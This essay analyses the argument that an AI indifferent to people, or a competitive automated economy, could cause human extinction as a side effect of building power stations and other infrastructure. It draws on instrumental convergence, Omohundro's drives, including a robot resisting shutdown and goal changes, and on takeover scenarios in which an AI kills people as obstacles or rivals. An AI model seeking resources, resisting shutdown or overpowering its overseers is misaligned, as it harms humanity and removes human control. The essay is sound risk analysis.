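# Side-effect extinction: could automated industry kill humanity without targeting it?

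## The argument and its five premises

Side-effect extinction is the death of all humans as an unintended result of activity aimed at something else. In writing about artificial intelligence, that activity is nearly always construction. Machines build mines, factories, power plants and data centres until the construction has taken or spoiled the land, air and water that people need, and humanity dies out.

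Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the claim in a 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. When people build a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be, he said, "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper". In this comparison, humans are the ants, and the builders are machines that outclass people about as thoroughly as people outclass ants.

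Building a skyscraper kills the ants on its site, but ants survive elsewhere because skyscrapers cover a tiny part of the land. The comparison ends in extinction only if building continues until no habitable ground is left, and most of the difficulty in the argument lies in showing that it would. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the line in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* to attack it on different grounds, objecting that Yudkowsky never explained to Klein how anyone would create such powerful machines. The comparison does assume that the machines exist, but the argument is only about what would happen to people if they did.

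### Some terms

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking and planning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave a similar definition in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but excluded companies and the scientific community because they are too loosely organized to count as a single intellect. The exclusion matters here because one version of the argument requires only an economy, not a single intellect.

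An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from what its makers intended. It is indifferent, as in the ant heap example, when it gives human survival no weight, for or against. A misaligned AI need not be indifferent, because its goals could include some skewed concern for people or some hostility to them.

Takeover means that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over human affairs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, similarly describes the risk as AI that is misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. Neither description mentions death. Humanity might survive a takeover, as many peoples have survived conquest, and could conceivably die out without one.

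Extinction is the death of every human being. Mass death is the death of a large share of humanity, with survivors. Writers on AI often blur the two, but the difference can be large. In a 2023 online discussion, one commenter estimated that a misaligned AI takeover would have a 50 percent chance of killing more than 99 percent of people and that, if it did, there was a two-in-three chance it would kill everyone. Those estimates imply a one-in-three chance of extinction after a takeover, and a one-in-six chance that more than 99 percent of people die but some survive. With eight billion people alive, the survivors could number tens of millions. The commenter called the numbers extremely rough and later added that both outcomes now looked notably less likely. "Existential risk" is a broader term. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) applies it to anything that would wipe out Earth-originating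 intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, which includes the permanent confinement of a surviving humanity.

### From grey goo to power stations

The forerunner of the argument is "grey goo", the fear that tiny self-copying machines might escape and eat the living world. The engineer Eric Drexler discussed it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Bostrom described bacteria-sized robots that feed on dirt or other organic matter and could eat, poison or burn the biosphere, or block out its sunlight. He ranked their deliberate release as the most likely sudden route to extinction. He ranked an accidental release well below it because engineers have simple ways to prevent one, such as making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild or keeping them in sealed containers.

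Grey goo grows out of control and kills without intent, but it does not plan, so it cannot look for a substitute when the rare chemical it needs runs out. A second scenario on Bostrom's list includes a planner. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A year later, Bostrom gave the better-known example of a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The encyclopedia-style entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) describes the human deaths as a side effect of the machine using up resources that people cannot live without.

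Yudkowsky's much-repeated line about atoms dates from 2006. A mailing-list reply by Hibbard (2006) shows that Yudkowsky was circulating a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes by early June of that year, and the version dated 31 August contains the line. The AI neither hates nor loves you, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote, but your body consists of "atoms which it can use for something else". The chapter was published as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). It imagines an AI that acquires molecular nanotechnology (the ability to assemble things atom by atom), perhaps within a week, and can then rearrange the matter of the solar system. Taken literally, the line describes people being used as raw material rather than dying from the loss of their habitat.

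Habitat loss became more prominent in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book coined the term "infrastructure profusion", which *Infrastructure profusion* (Pablo, 2022) defines as the transformation of large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the expense of humanity's long-term potential. The definition does not specify whether anybody dies. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom suggested that an AI certain that people cannot interfere with it might have no reason to target them, and that they could die of "habitat destruction" instead. In the passage, which the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, the AI uses nanotechnology to cover the Earth's surface within days or weeks with solar panels, nuclear reactors, rocket launchers and computing centres with cooling towers.

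Nate Soares, now president of Yudkowsky's institute, wrote a short, plain defence of the idea in *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023). He was responding to people who expect an indifferent AI to leave the Earth alone because space holds so much more energy. He answered that an AI can take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, and that the biosphere is worth taking as long as it yields more energy than harvesting it uses. Citing a figure from memory, he estimated that the living matter on a square metre of Earth holds about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to that area in a day. And if the AI encloses the Sun to collect its output, the Earth freezes even if the AI never harvests the biosphere.

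The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that Soares had picked the wrong mechanism. He wrote that the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more important and much more plausible danger than an enclosed Sun, since a civilisation that develops as fast as it can will wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people. But he also thought that keeping the Earth livable would require very little of an AI's resources, so even a faint preference for human survival could be enough to make it do so. Soares answered that his post concerned only an AI with no such preference. The exchange separates the question of what an indifferent AI would do from the question of whether an AI would be indifferent, which the line about atoms had combined.

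Yudkowsky and Soares made the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their account, an AI keeps building power stations until their heat makes the planet too hot for people. Hiscott (2025), who summarised the book for the magazine *AI Frontiers*, highlights its comparison with orangutans, which lose their forests to people who want the land and bear them no ill will. The book's companion page for the chapter on motives, *Its Favorite Things*, mainly argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Soares repeated the argument on a podcast, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), describing an AI that keeps adding infrastructure "even to the exclusion of humans' ability to live on the planet".

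Over two decades, the imagined cause of human extinction has changed from the dismantling of the solar system to the construction of too many power stations. The later versions of the argument are easier to test because engineers and economists know a good deal about power stations.

### The premises

In 2016 Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a version of the argument as numbered statements and asked which he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but said the rest of the first statement had too much jargon for him to judge. This method is still a good one, but Yudkowsky's opening statements were about goals and the means to them. The version with factories and power stations also makes claims about industry and the Earth, so it needs five premises.

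1. Some AI system, or group of systems, can always use more energy and matter, and gives human survival no weight or too little.
2. People cannot stop it.
3. Automated industry can grow to planetary scale.
4. At that scale the Earth no longer supports human life.
5. The builders neither hold back nor set aside a refuge for people.

Premise 1 describes an AI that seeks resources and lacks concern for people. The resource-seeking is supposed to follow from instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals require the same means, such as energy, matter and computing power. Soares told Greenberg that this thesis is central because it links "AIs will pursue strange things" to "people will die". The words "or too little" cover an AI that values people, but less than what it could build where they live.

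Premise 2 brings takeover into the argument. The premise holds if people fight and lose, or if they notice the danger too late to act.

Premise 3 is about industrial expansion, the rapid growth of mines, factories, power plants and data centres run by machines. This growth needs a closed production loop, a set of industries that can maintain and copy itself without human labour. Without one, an industry that killed its workers would soon stop running. With one, output could double repeatedly. Ten doublings would multiply it by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million.

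Heat, lost farmland, blocked sunlight and poisoned air could each make premise 4 true. The version in the 2025 book relies on waste heat, which is what almost all used energy eventually becomes. For humanity to go extinct, conditions must leave nobody alive anywhere, including in bunkers and on remote islands. Killing most people would not be enough, since a planet that can no longer feed eight billion people might still feed ten thousand.

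Premise 5 therefore has to be a separate premise. Industry might be able to ruin the Earth but stop before it does, or its builders might keep one region cool and supplied with food. How likely this is depends on the cost of sparing, which is the share of its resources, or the delay, that a system would have to accept to keep humans alive. That share can look tiny. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky puts the Earth's share of the Sun's light at less than one part in two billion, but he denies that this is a reason to expect an AI to give it up. Premise 5 follows from premise 1 if the system is wholly indifferent to people and has no use for them, but if it cares about them a little, whether it spares them depends on the cost of sparing.

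The conclusion depends on all five premises, so modest doubts about each add up. If each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has about a 59 percent chance. At 70 percent each, the figure falls to 17 percent. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, and they cover only one route to extinction. Rejecting premise 3 because robots will never run a whole economy does not rule out deliberate killing, in which human deaths are the goal or the chosen means to it. Deliberate killing requires much less building.

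Critics have challenged some premises more than others. Newport doubts that the system in premise 1 will exist. A review of the 2025 book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls its thesis unproven and lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Two of these correspond to premises 1 and 2, and none concerns the physical claims in premises 3 and 4. Christiano objects to premises 1 and 5 but mostly accepts premise 4.

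In a second version of the argument, no AI seizes power. Companies and governments keep automating because their rivals do, and the machine economy grows, meaning the industries needed to make and maintain machines rather than those that serve only humans. In premise 1, the demand for energy and matter now comes from competition among many owners and their systems. Each AI may do exactly what its owner asks, while no one in the contest gives enough weight to the survival of people in general. In premise 2, "cannot stop it" becomes "do not stop it", either because people cannot agree to or because they no longer have the income and influence to insist. Premises 3 and 4 stay the same, since a power station gives off the same heat whoever ordered it. Premise 5 keeps its wording but needs a new reason, which is that a firm or country that holds back falls behind those that do not.

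## Killed as a side effect, an obstacle, a material or a target

In Yudkowsky's line about atoms, people are killed for their matter, while in Bostrom's "habitat destruction" they die because they lose their land. People can be killed as a side effect of a plan, as an obstacle to it, as material for it or as its target. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask whether the plan would have gone differently if the people had never been there, and whether it would still succeed if they survived.

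| Relation | What happens | If the people had never been there | If they somehow survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | The builder does something else, and people die of it | Nothing changes | The plan still succeeds |
| Obstacle | People are in the way, and the builder removes them | The plan gets easier | The plan succeeds if they can no longer interfere |
| Material | The builder uses their bodies or their habitat | The builder loses the bodies but still has the land | The plan succeeds if the builder still gets the matter or the land |
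| Target | The builder wants them dead, for its own sake or for what the deaths achieve | There is nobody to kill | The plan fails |

Bodies and habitat share a row, but the first question has a different answer for each. A builder that uses human bodies would be worse off on a planet without people, while one that uses farmland would not, because it needs the land and not the farmers. If the farmers starve, their deaths are a side effect, even though the builder has taken everything they lived on.

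### Intended and foreseen harm

Philosophers have argued for centuries about how killing someone as a side effect differs from killing them as an obstacle, a material or a target. Thomas Aquinas held that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if they aim to save their own life and not to kill. Later writers developed this into the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains it, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end.

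The usual illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while the tactical bomber hits a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Only the terror bomber intends the deaths, even if both kill the same number of people with equal certainty. Deaths can therefore be foreseen and still be unintended in this sense, so an AI that knows its power stations will kill everyone may still be killing by side effect.

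Calling a death a side effect does not excuse it. The doctrine of double effect permits unintended harm only if the good achieved is in proportion to it, and the political philosopher Michael Walzer added that people who cause foreseen harm must accept some risk or give up some benefit to reduce it. An indifferent AI would meet neither condition. Company directors who know what their factories are doing to the food supply could meet both, and would be at fault if they didn't.

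Here, an agent intends what its plan relies on, so the idea can apply to a planning machine whether or not the machine feels anything. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) discusses a narrow view, on which an agent intends only what it believes to be the minimum needed for its goal. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had noticed that, on this view, even the terror bomber does not intend to kill civilians, because he needs them only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders.

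Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote an example from Philippa Foot. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as flood water rises. They have a stick of dynamite, and might plead that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". An AI that dismantles people for their carbon could similarly plead that it wanted only their atoms, not their deaths. Foot thought defenders of the doctrine of double effect would rightly reject the explorers' plea, but she admitted they would struggle to say how close a harm must be to the aim to count as part of it. Nobody has clearly solved this "problem of closeness".

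### Quinn's distinction

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1989) proposed a test that doesn't depend on whether the agent intends the harm. If the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to get what it wants, and harms them by doing so, Quinn called it direct agency. Otherwise he called it indirect. The terror bomber's agency is direct because he intends his bombs to hit the civilians, whether or not he intends their deaths. An AI that feeds people into a furnace also acts directly, because it intends to put them there. An AI that covers a wheat field with solar panels may harm people only indirectly, since it need not intend anything for those who would have eaten the wheat.

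Quinn also divided direct agency into two kinds. Opportunistic agency "benefits from the presence of the victim", while eliminative agency "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents". These correspond to killing people as material and as obstacles, respectively. He suggested that opportunistic harm is harder to justify, because the agent treats the victim as available for its purposes. The terror bomber is also an opportunist, but he exploits the deaths themselves, so the table lists targets separately. Quinn's scheme adds little about killing for its own sake, which hardly anyone defends.

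McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, argues that removing a person who is an obstacle involves deliberately killing them as a means, even though the killer makes no use of them. In his example, someone fleeing a murderer must cross a narrow, wobbly bridge with a hiker on it. Shaking the bridge to tip the hiker off would be killing her to remove an obstacle, but if the fugitive runs across knowing that the hiker will fall, and is ready to leap over her if she hangs on, her death is a side effect.

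In the second version, the hiker is what Gerhard Øverland called a moral obstacle. Her presence is a reason not to run, even though she doesn't physically block the way. To an indifferent AI, no one is a moral obstacle. People living where it builds either hinder the work or make no difference to it, and staying out of the way doesn't protect them.

### Critch and Tsimerman's decision tree

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the computer scientist Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman classify whole catastrophes instead of single deaths. They use "omnicide" for events that kill all or almost all humans, so the word covers extinction and some mass deaths that fall short of it. It leaves out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, which they set aside because it is slower.

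The first question in their decision tree is whether anyone intended to kill. If not, the omnicide is unintentional. If so, it is classified by whether the intent was that of states, other institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI itself. A scenario that fits more than one of these five categories goes into the earliest. Because the tree sorts intentional killing by who did it, it has no separate categories for people killed as obstacles, materials or targets.

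Critch and Tsimerman also classify a whole omnicide as intentional if someone means to kill only some people and almost everyone dies as a result. In their story about states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a line. Each counterattack sets off a larger one, and the war kills almost everybody, though no leader wanted that. They compare this rule to transferred intent in homicide law. As they describe it, when one intended murder also kills many other people, the law treats all the deaths as mass murder.

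This rule departs from the doctrine of double effect. A philosopher using that doctrine would consider each group of victims separately, and might well call deaths in a distant neutral country a side effect of the war. Under the rule, those deaths get the same label as the attacks that started the war. This has a practical justification, since the way to prevent those deaths is to prevent the war. But the rule depends heavily on the words "as a result", as one of the cases below shows.

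### Hard cases

If a builder replaces farmland with solar panels, the resulting famine is a by-product, because the builder needs only land and sunlight and an empty field would serve just as well. Many readers will still want to call it murder. One reason may be that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, as research by the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley from a rare wildflower onto a workman. People are much more inclined to say that this person meant to kill the workman than they would be if the diversion had saved five lives. Trading humanity for solar panels resembles the wildflower case, so readers who feel strongly that the killing was deliberate may mostly be reacting to how monstrous it was.

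The case is harder if the AI evicts the farmers. Fischer and colleagues imagine that Jack lies to get Sam out of a library so that he can ask Mary for a date in private, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way to the coffeehouse. Quinn's definition seems to count this as direct harm, because Jack deliberately got Sam out of the way and Sam died as a result. *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, a later defence of Quinn's distinction, applies it only to harm that the agent foresees. This restriction excludes Jack's case, but not that of an AI that moves people to a desert where it knows they will starve. Even so, the AI's plan requires only that they leave. Their deaths are neither its goal nor its means, so if everyone died this way, it would be an especially callous kind of side-effect extinction.

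*The biosphere burned for fuel.* Soares's AI would harvest living matter, which is mostly plants. It could take nearly all of it without touching a person, and people would starve as a side effect. If it burns the people too, they die as material, and that has to count as deliberate killing. Otherwise, as Foot's explorers show, any killer could escape the charge by describing the aim narrowly enough. Critch and Tsimerman classify a similar ending as intentional omnicide by AI. In their story, machines that no longer need human workers start using the biosphere, including humans, as fuel and building material. But those machines have already won a war against part of humanity, so the story would probably count as intentional even without the harvest.

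*The Sun enclosed by collectors.* The collectors would certainly kill everyone on Earth, and no case is more clearly a side effect. They would gather the same energy if the Earth had never held life, and nobody on the ground is in the way or of any use.

*An AI might kill humans so that they cannot build a rival AI.* *But why would the AI kill us?* gives this as a separate argument. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real threat to the first. Soares thought that dismantling humanity would be easier than monitoring it well enough to catch every attempt, and asked, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" In this case people die as obstacles, and also as material if the AI keeps the parts. A commenter replied that several superintelligent police officers per human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive. If so, the AI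 could remove the threat without killing anyone, and killing would be only one of the means available to it.

Soares offered this as one more reason why an AI *indifferent* to people would kill them. Such an AI could still kill everyone on purpose, just as a farmer with no grudge against rats poisons them. In his reply under the post, Christiano added a case in which the AI uses the deaths to coerce people. A weak AI might make threats, and carry them out, to force people to back down. Like the terror bomber, it could do this without hating the people it kills.

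Suppose protesters lie down in front of machines that are clearing the last farmland for construction, and the machines kill them to continue the work. The protesters die as obstacles. Everyone else starves later because the farmland is gone, so their deaths are a side effect. Which label should the whole event get?

A version of this problem arises in Critch and Tsimerman's story of *unintentional* omnicide, in which machines outbid people for farmland. They introduce it as a story in which nobody involved has the goal of killing humans. But towards the end some people try to win back political control by force, and the machines quickly kill them "as pests". Pest control is intentional killing, and the first question in the tree is whether the omnicide was "somehow undergirded by an intent to kill", so the story does not fit neatly into the category it is supposed to illustrate.

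They could defend the label by pointing to the phrase "as a result". Most of the victims starve because farming has stopped, not because machines shot the rebels. In an ordinary case of transferred intent, a bullet meant for one person hits another, so a single act does all the killing. Here the shooting and the paving are separate acts. The story also leaves little doubt that the rebels would have lost anyway because they were outnumbered and outmatched.

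That defence works only if the rebels had no chance of success. If they had been strong enough to bring farming back, killing them would have been part of what caused the famine, and the rule would classify the entire event as intentional omnicide. The label therefore depends on whether a crushed rebellion might have succeeded, which would be hard to settle. A better test is whether everyone would still have died without the deliberate killings. If so, the event is side-effect extinction, even though it included some murders. If not, the extinction depended on deliberate killing, regardless of how the last victims died.

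If side-effect extinction excludes all deliberate killing, it covers fewer cases than the ant heap comparison suggests. Unlike ants, starving people try to stop whatever is starving them. An extinction without deliberate killing would have to happen too fast for people to resist, or to people who don't understand the cause or are too weak to pose a threat.

### What depends on the label

The label affects where a warning could come from. An overseer who searched an AI's plans for an intention to kill might find one in the plan to remove potential rivals, but would find none in the solar-panel plan, because the famine is not a step in it. To catch that danger, the overseer would have to work out how the plan affects people it never mentions. But panels spreading over farmland are hard to hide. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's intentional stories, a robotics company develops a lethal pathogen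 in secret, and the world learns of it when people start dying.

An AI's reason for killing people also affects which changes of motive would help. If it kills them because they might build a competitor, they could try to make themselves harmless, perhaps by giving up the chip factories they would need. Being harmless would not protect them from an AI that wants their land. That AI would have to place some value on the people living there, or be made to pay for what it takes.

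Remedies differ for the same reason. A cap on how much land or heat industry may use would directly address death by construction but would do nothing about a pathogen or an automated war. Critch and Tsimerman agree that each kind of omnicide needs different preventive measures, but they do not propose any, because choosing them raises political questions about who should hold the power to prevent omnicide.

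The same number of people die however the extinction is classified, and humanity has to avoid all five kinds to survive.

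## Why a system indifferent to people would build where they live

Premise 1 is that some system can always use more energy and matter, and that it gives human survival no weight or too little. The case for the first part rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. If this is right, we can predict that an AI will find a use for farmland without knowing what it is trying to achieve.

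### From chess to land

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a chess-playing robot, which he used again in a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

A robot built to play chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play while it is off. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would play less chess if someone changed the goal to draughts. Better software would improve every future game, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. Space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, including chess. This reasoning holds as long as the robot's goal gives it no reason to care who gets hurt, even if it dislikes no one.

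Bostrom (2012) generalized these observations in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals (the things an agent values for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Great intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee humane goals, but it does make an agent better at spotting useful means.

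Bostrom argued that even a machine with no one to impress would keep collecting resources after it had enough to run itself. It could turn extra matter into computers, backup systems or defences. Getting more also takes less effort as technology improves, since a single self-copying probe could start the harvest of other star systems. Even a system that cared about only one small place would have reasons to harvest everywhere else, both to calculate how best to arrange that place and to guard it. People would probably be living in the area it had reason to harvest.

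An AI with purely digital goals would still need chips, electricity and cooling. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, from the companion site to the 2025 book, compares such an AI to human miners. People have no inborn interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig enormous pits because they want things made of metal.

Bostrom allows that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks easy ways to gather resources and turn them into something useful, or if it faces rivals of similar strength. His confident predictions are about a superintelligence that nobody can oppose.

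### A universe made of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides a universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, an agent splits its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one. More resources make more actions possible, and an action can change the region, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's final score is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, and by assumption it always follows the plan with the highest score. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

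The proofs use what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch". This is a series of actions in a region that may need resources up front but returns all of them, and at some point produces extra. Building solar panels is their example, since panels cost energy to make and later repay it. They prove three results about such a region:

- If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the cheap lunch needs nothing that its best plan uses elsewhere, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region.
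- If those resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then *every* best plan takes resources from the region.
- The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

The paper illustrates this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells containing a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by how much it values each region.

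In a simple example, an agent values region A, whose four cells all start as 0s, and people live in region H, whose four cells all start as 1s. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves H alone, it has to burn two of A's cells for the energy to turn the other two into 1s, but if it burns all of H, it can turn every cell in A into a 1.

| Plan | 1s in A | 1s left in H | Score if a 1 in H is worth 0 | Score if it is worth 0.25 | Score if it is worth 0.75 |
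|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave H alone | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Burn all of H | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The indifferent agent burns H, and so does the agent that values a 1 in H a quarter as much as a 1 in A. The switch comes at one half. Burning H gains the agent two points in A and costs it four times whatever a 1 in H is worth, so above one half the loss is bigger than the gain. (Burning only part of H never beats the better of these two plans.)

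Even an agent that gives H a high weight may destroy the people living there. Suppose people can live in H only if it reads 1, 0, 1, 0. An agent that values H highly for its 1s will turn the 0s into 1s or burn them for energy, and either change destroys the pattern. To keep people safe, the agent has to value the feature of H that they depend on, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a machine's preferences are unlikely to match human ones by luck.

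The model's assumptions limit how far it applies to a real planet. The agent always finds the best plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit comes close to assuming omniscience, and it stands outside the universe it acts on. The regions affect each other only through resources, so wrecking H can never poison A. The people in H are treated as part of the environment, and the agent can predict their behaviour. If they fight back, the resources needed to overcome them must be counted as part of what the harvest uses up. If that amount is high enough, there is no "cheap lunch" and the theorems don't apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept a version of this. They expect a rational agent to trade with people as long as trade brings in more than seizure would, and to stop once it is powerful enough for seizure to bring in more. So the model supports premise 1 only if premise 2 also holds, meaning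 that people cannot stop the system.

### Sun and biosphere

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an indifferent AI would take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere. In the toy model, a harvest has to return more than it uses, and it must not tie up anything that would yield more elsewhere. A robot clearing a forest cannot spend the same week building solar collectors in space, so an AI with few machines might leave the Earth's poorer sites for later. This delay would last only while machines were scarce, which would not be long if they could build more machines.

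Soares recalled that the biosphere holds energy equal to about ten days of sunlight, which agrees with his earlier paper. In it, Benson-Tilsen and Soares give around 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight per square metre per day and around 10<sup>8</sup> joules in the biomass on an average square metre of land.

A rough calculation from global totals gives a similar figure. Land plants contain roughly 450 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 900 billion tonnes of dry matter. Spread over all the land on Earth, that is about six kilograms per square metre. Dry plant matter releases around 18 million joules per kilogram when it burns, so the plants on an average square metre hold about 1.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> joules. The same square metre receives about 1.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day, so the plants hold about seven days' worth. Ten is a fair round number, given how much forests differ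 from deserts.

But the biosphere is a small source of energy compared with sunlight, which keeps arriving after the biomass has been burned. By Soares's numbers, ten days of sunlight match the energy in the biomass, and a year of sunlight provides more than thirty times as much. Christiano told him that the energy in the biosphere was negligible compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping the Earth livable. An AI that plans more than a few weeks ahead has much more reason to take the land than to take what grows on it, so the danger to people comes mainly from losing their land, not from being used as fuel.

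### Goals that can be finished

All of this assumes a goal that always benefits from more resources, but many goals need only a limited amount. Someone who wants a cup of coffee stops after getting one, and perhaps an AI could be as easy to satisfy.

In a footnote, Bostrom considered a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain that there are 32 or that each one meets the specification, so it checks, then checks again with better instruments. Each check raises its expected score by less than the one before, but a machine that maximises that score will keep acquiring resources for more checks as long as checking carries no penalty and nothing else scores higher.

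The example depends heavily on that last condition. If the machine is already 99.9999 percent sure it has succeeded, another check can gain it at most a millionth of the goal's value, so any larger penalty for using resources would stop it. The example shows that a limited goal doesn't by itself limit the machine's effort, but such limits may still be possible.

Another proposal is to build an agent that "satisfices", as the economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956, by accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that building a powerful maximiser might also be good enough. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with the example of a very lazy person who can build tireless genies as servants, which might be the laziest thing to do. These arguments show only that a satisficer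 might build a maximiser. Many good-enough plans don't involve building one, and which plan the agent picks depends on how it searches, though it would only have to build a maximiser once for the proposal to fail.

Yudkowsky puts more weight on a commercial argument. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would regard it as a failure and build another. Companies want machines that can cure cancer, so they train them on harder and harder problems, and the training rewards noticing errors, backing up and trying another route. He compares such machines to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without anything resembling human passion. A version that let its opponent keep a pawn or two when a win was certain would be more complicated to build. He suspects that limits make goals more complicated too, so if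 training leaves a system with a jumble of a hundred goals, at least one of them probably has no upper limit.

The commercial point is strong, but Stockfish can serve as an example for either side. A faster computer would help it win, yet it never tries to get one because it only searches through moves on a board. Tenacity within a task is different from a drive to acquire resources outside it, and training on hard problems is direct evidence only for tenacity. The gap narrows as companies build agents that plan over more of the world and can choose to get a faster computer.

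### Minsky's machine

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an often-repeated example of how a limited goal could have vast consequences. He speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had verified it (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge said he guided the search from a simpler mathematical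 setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

The proof didn't require a planet's worth of computers, though Minsky's example had made it seem natural that a problem this hard might. The proof also counts against the idea that only a machine willing to go to any lengths can solve the hardest problems.

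It is much weaker evidence about convergence. Alpöge picked the problem and steered the search, so nobody was relying on a machine whose only final goal was the proof and which was free to gather whatever might help. Such a machine couldn't predict how much computing power it would need, so it would have reason to start collecting it early. After finding the proof, the machine might keep checking it, like the machine with the 32 paperclips.

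### What the critics say

Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that something would help with most goals to the claim that most agents will pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that resources are useful but denies that the second claim follows from the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control.

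Thorstad had already examined the toy model in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). He finds it plausible, and not very interesting, that an agent with no concern for a region will strip it, just as he grinds coffee beans because he cares little for their welfare. But the model gives no reason to expect that the human region will get a low weight. Designers choose the weights and could give that region a high one. In the two-region example above, anything over one half would be enough. They could also cap the agent's score, make the agent averse to risk, or have it mark down any plan that people would probably judge catastrophic.

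The obvious reply is the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, since a high weight on the wrong feature of H protects nobody. Thorstad answers that the claim that human preferences are too complicated to capture goes well beyond the theorems. He is right, because the theorems describe what an indifferent agent would do, and whether designers will end up with one is an engineering question.

Other critics doubt that convergence is as strong as claimed. J. Dmitri Gallow asked what can be predicted about an agent whose desires are picked at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes his answer: random desires bias an agent towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds such biases only towards keeping options open, keeping one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Getting rid of humanity might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents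 to deal with.

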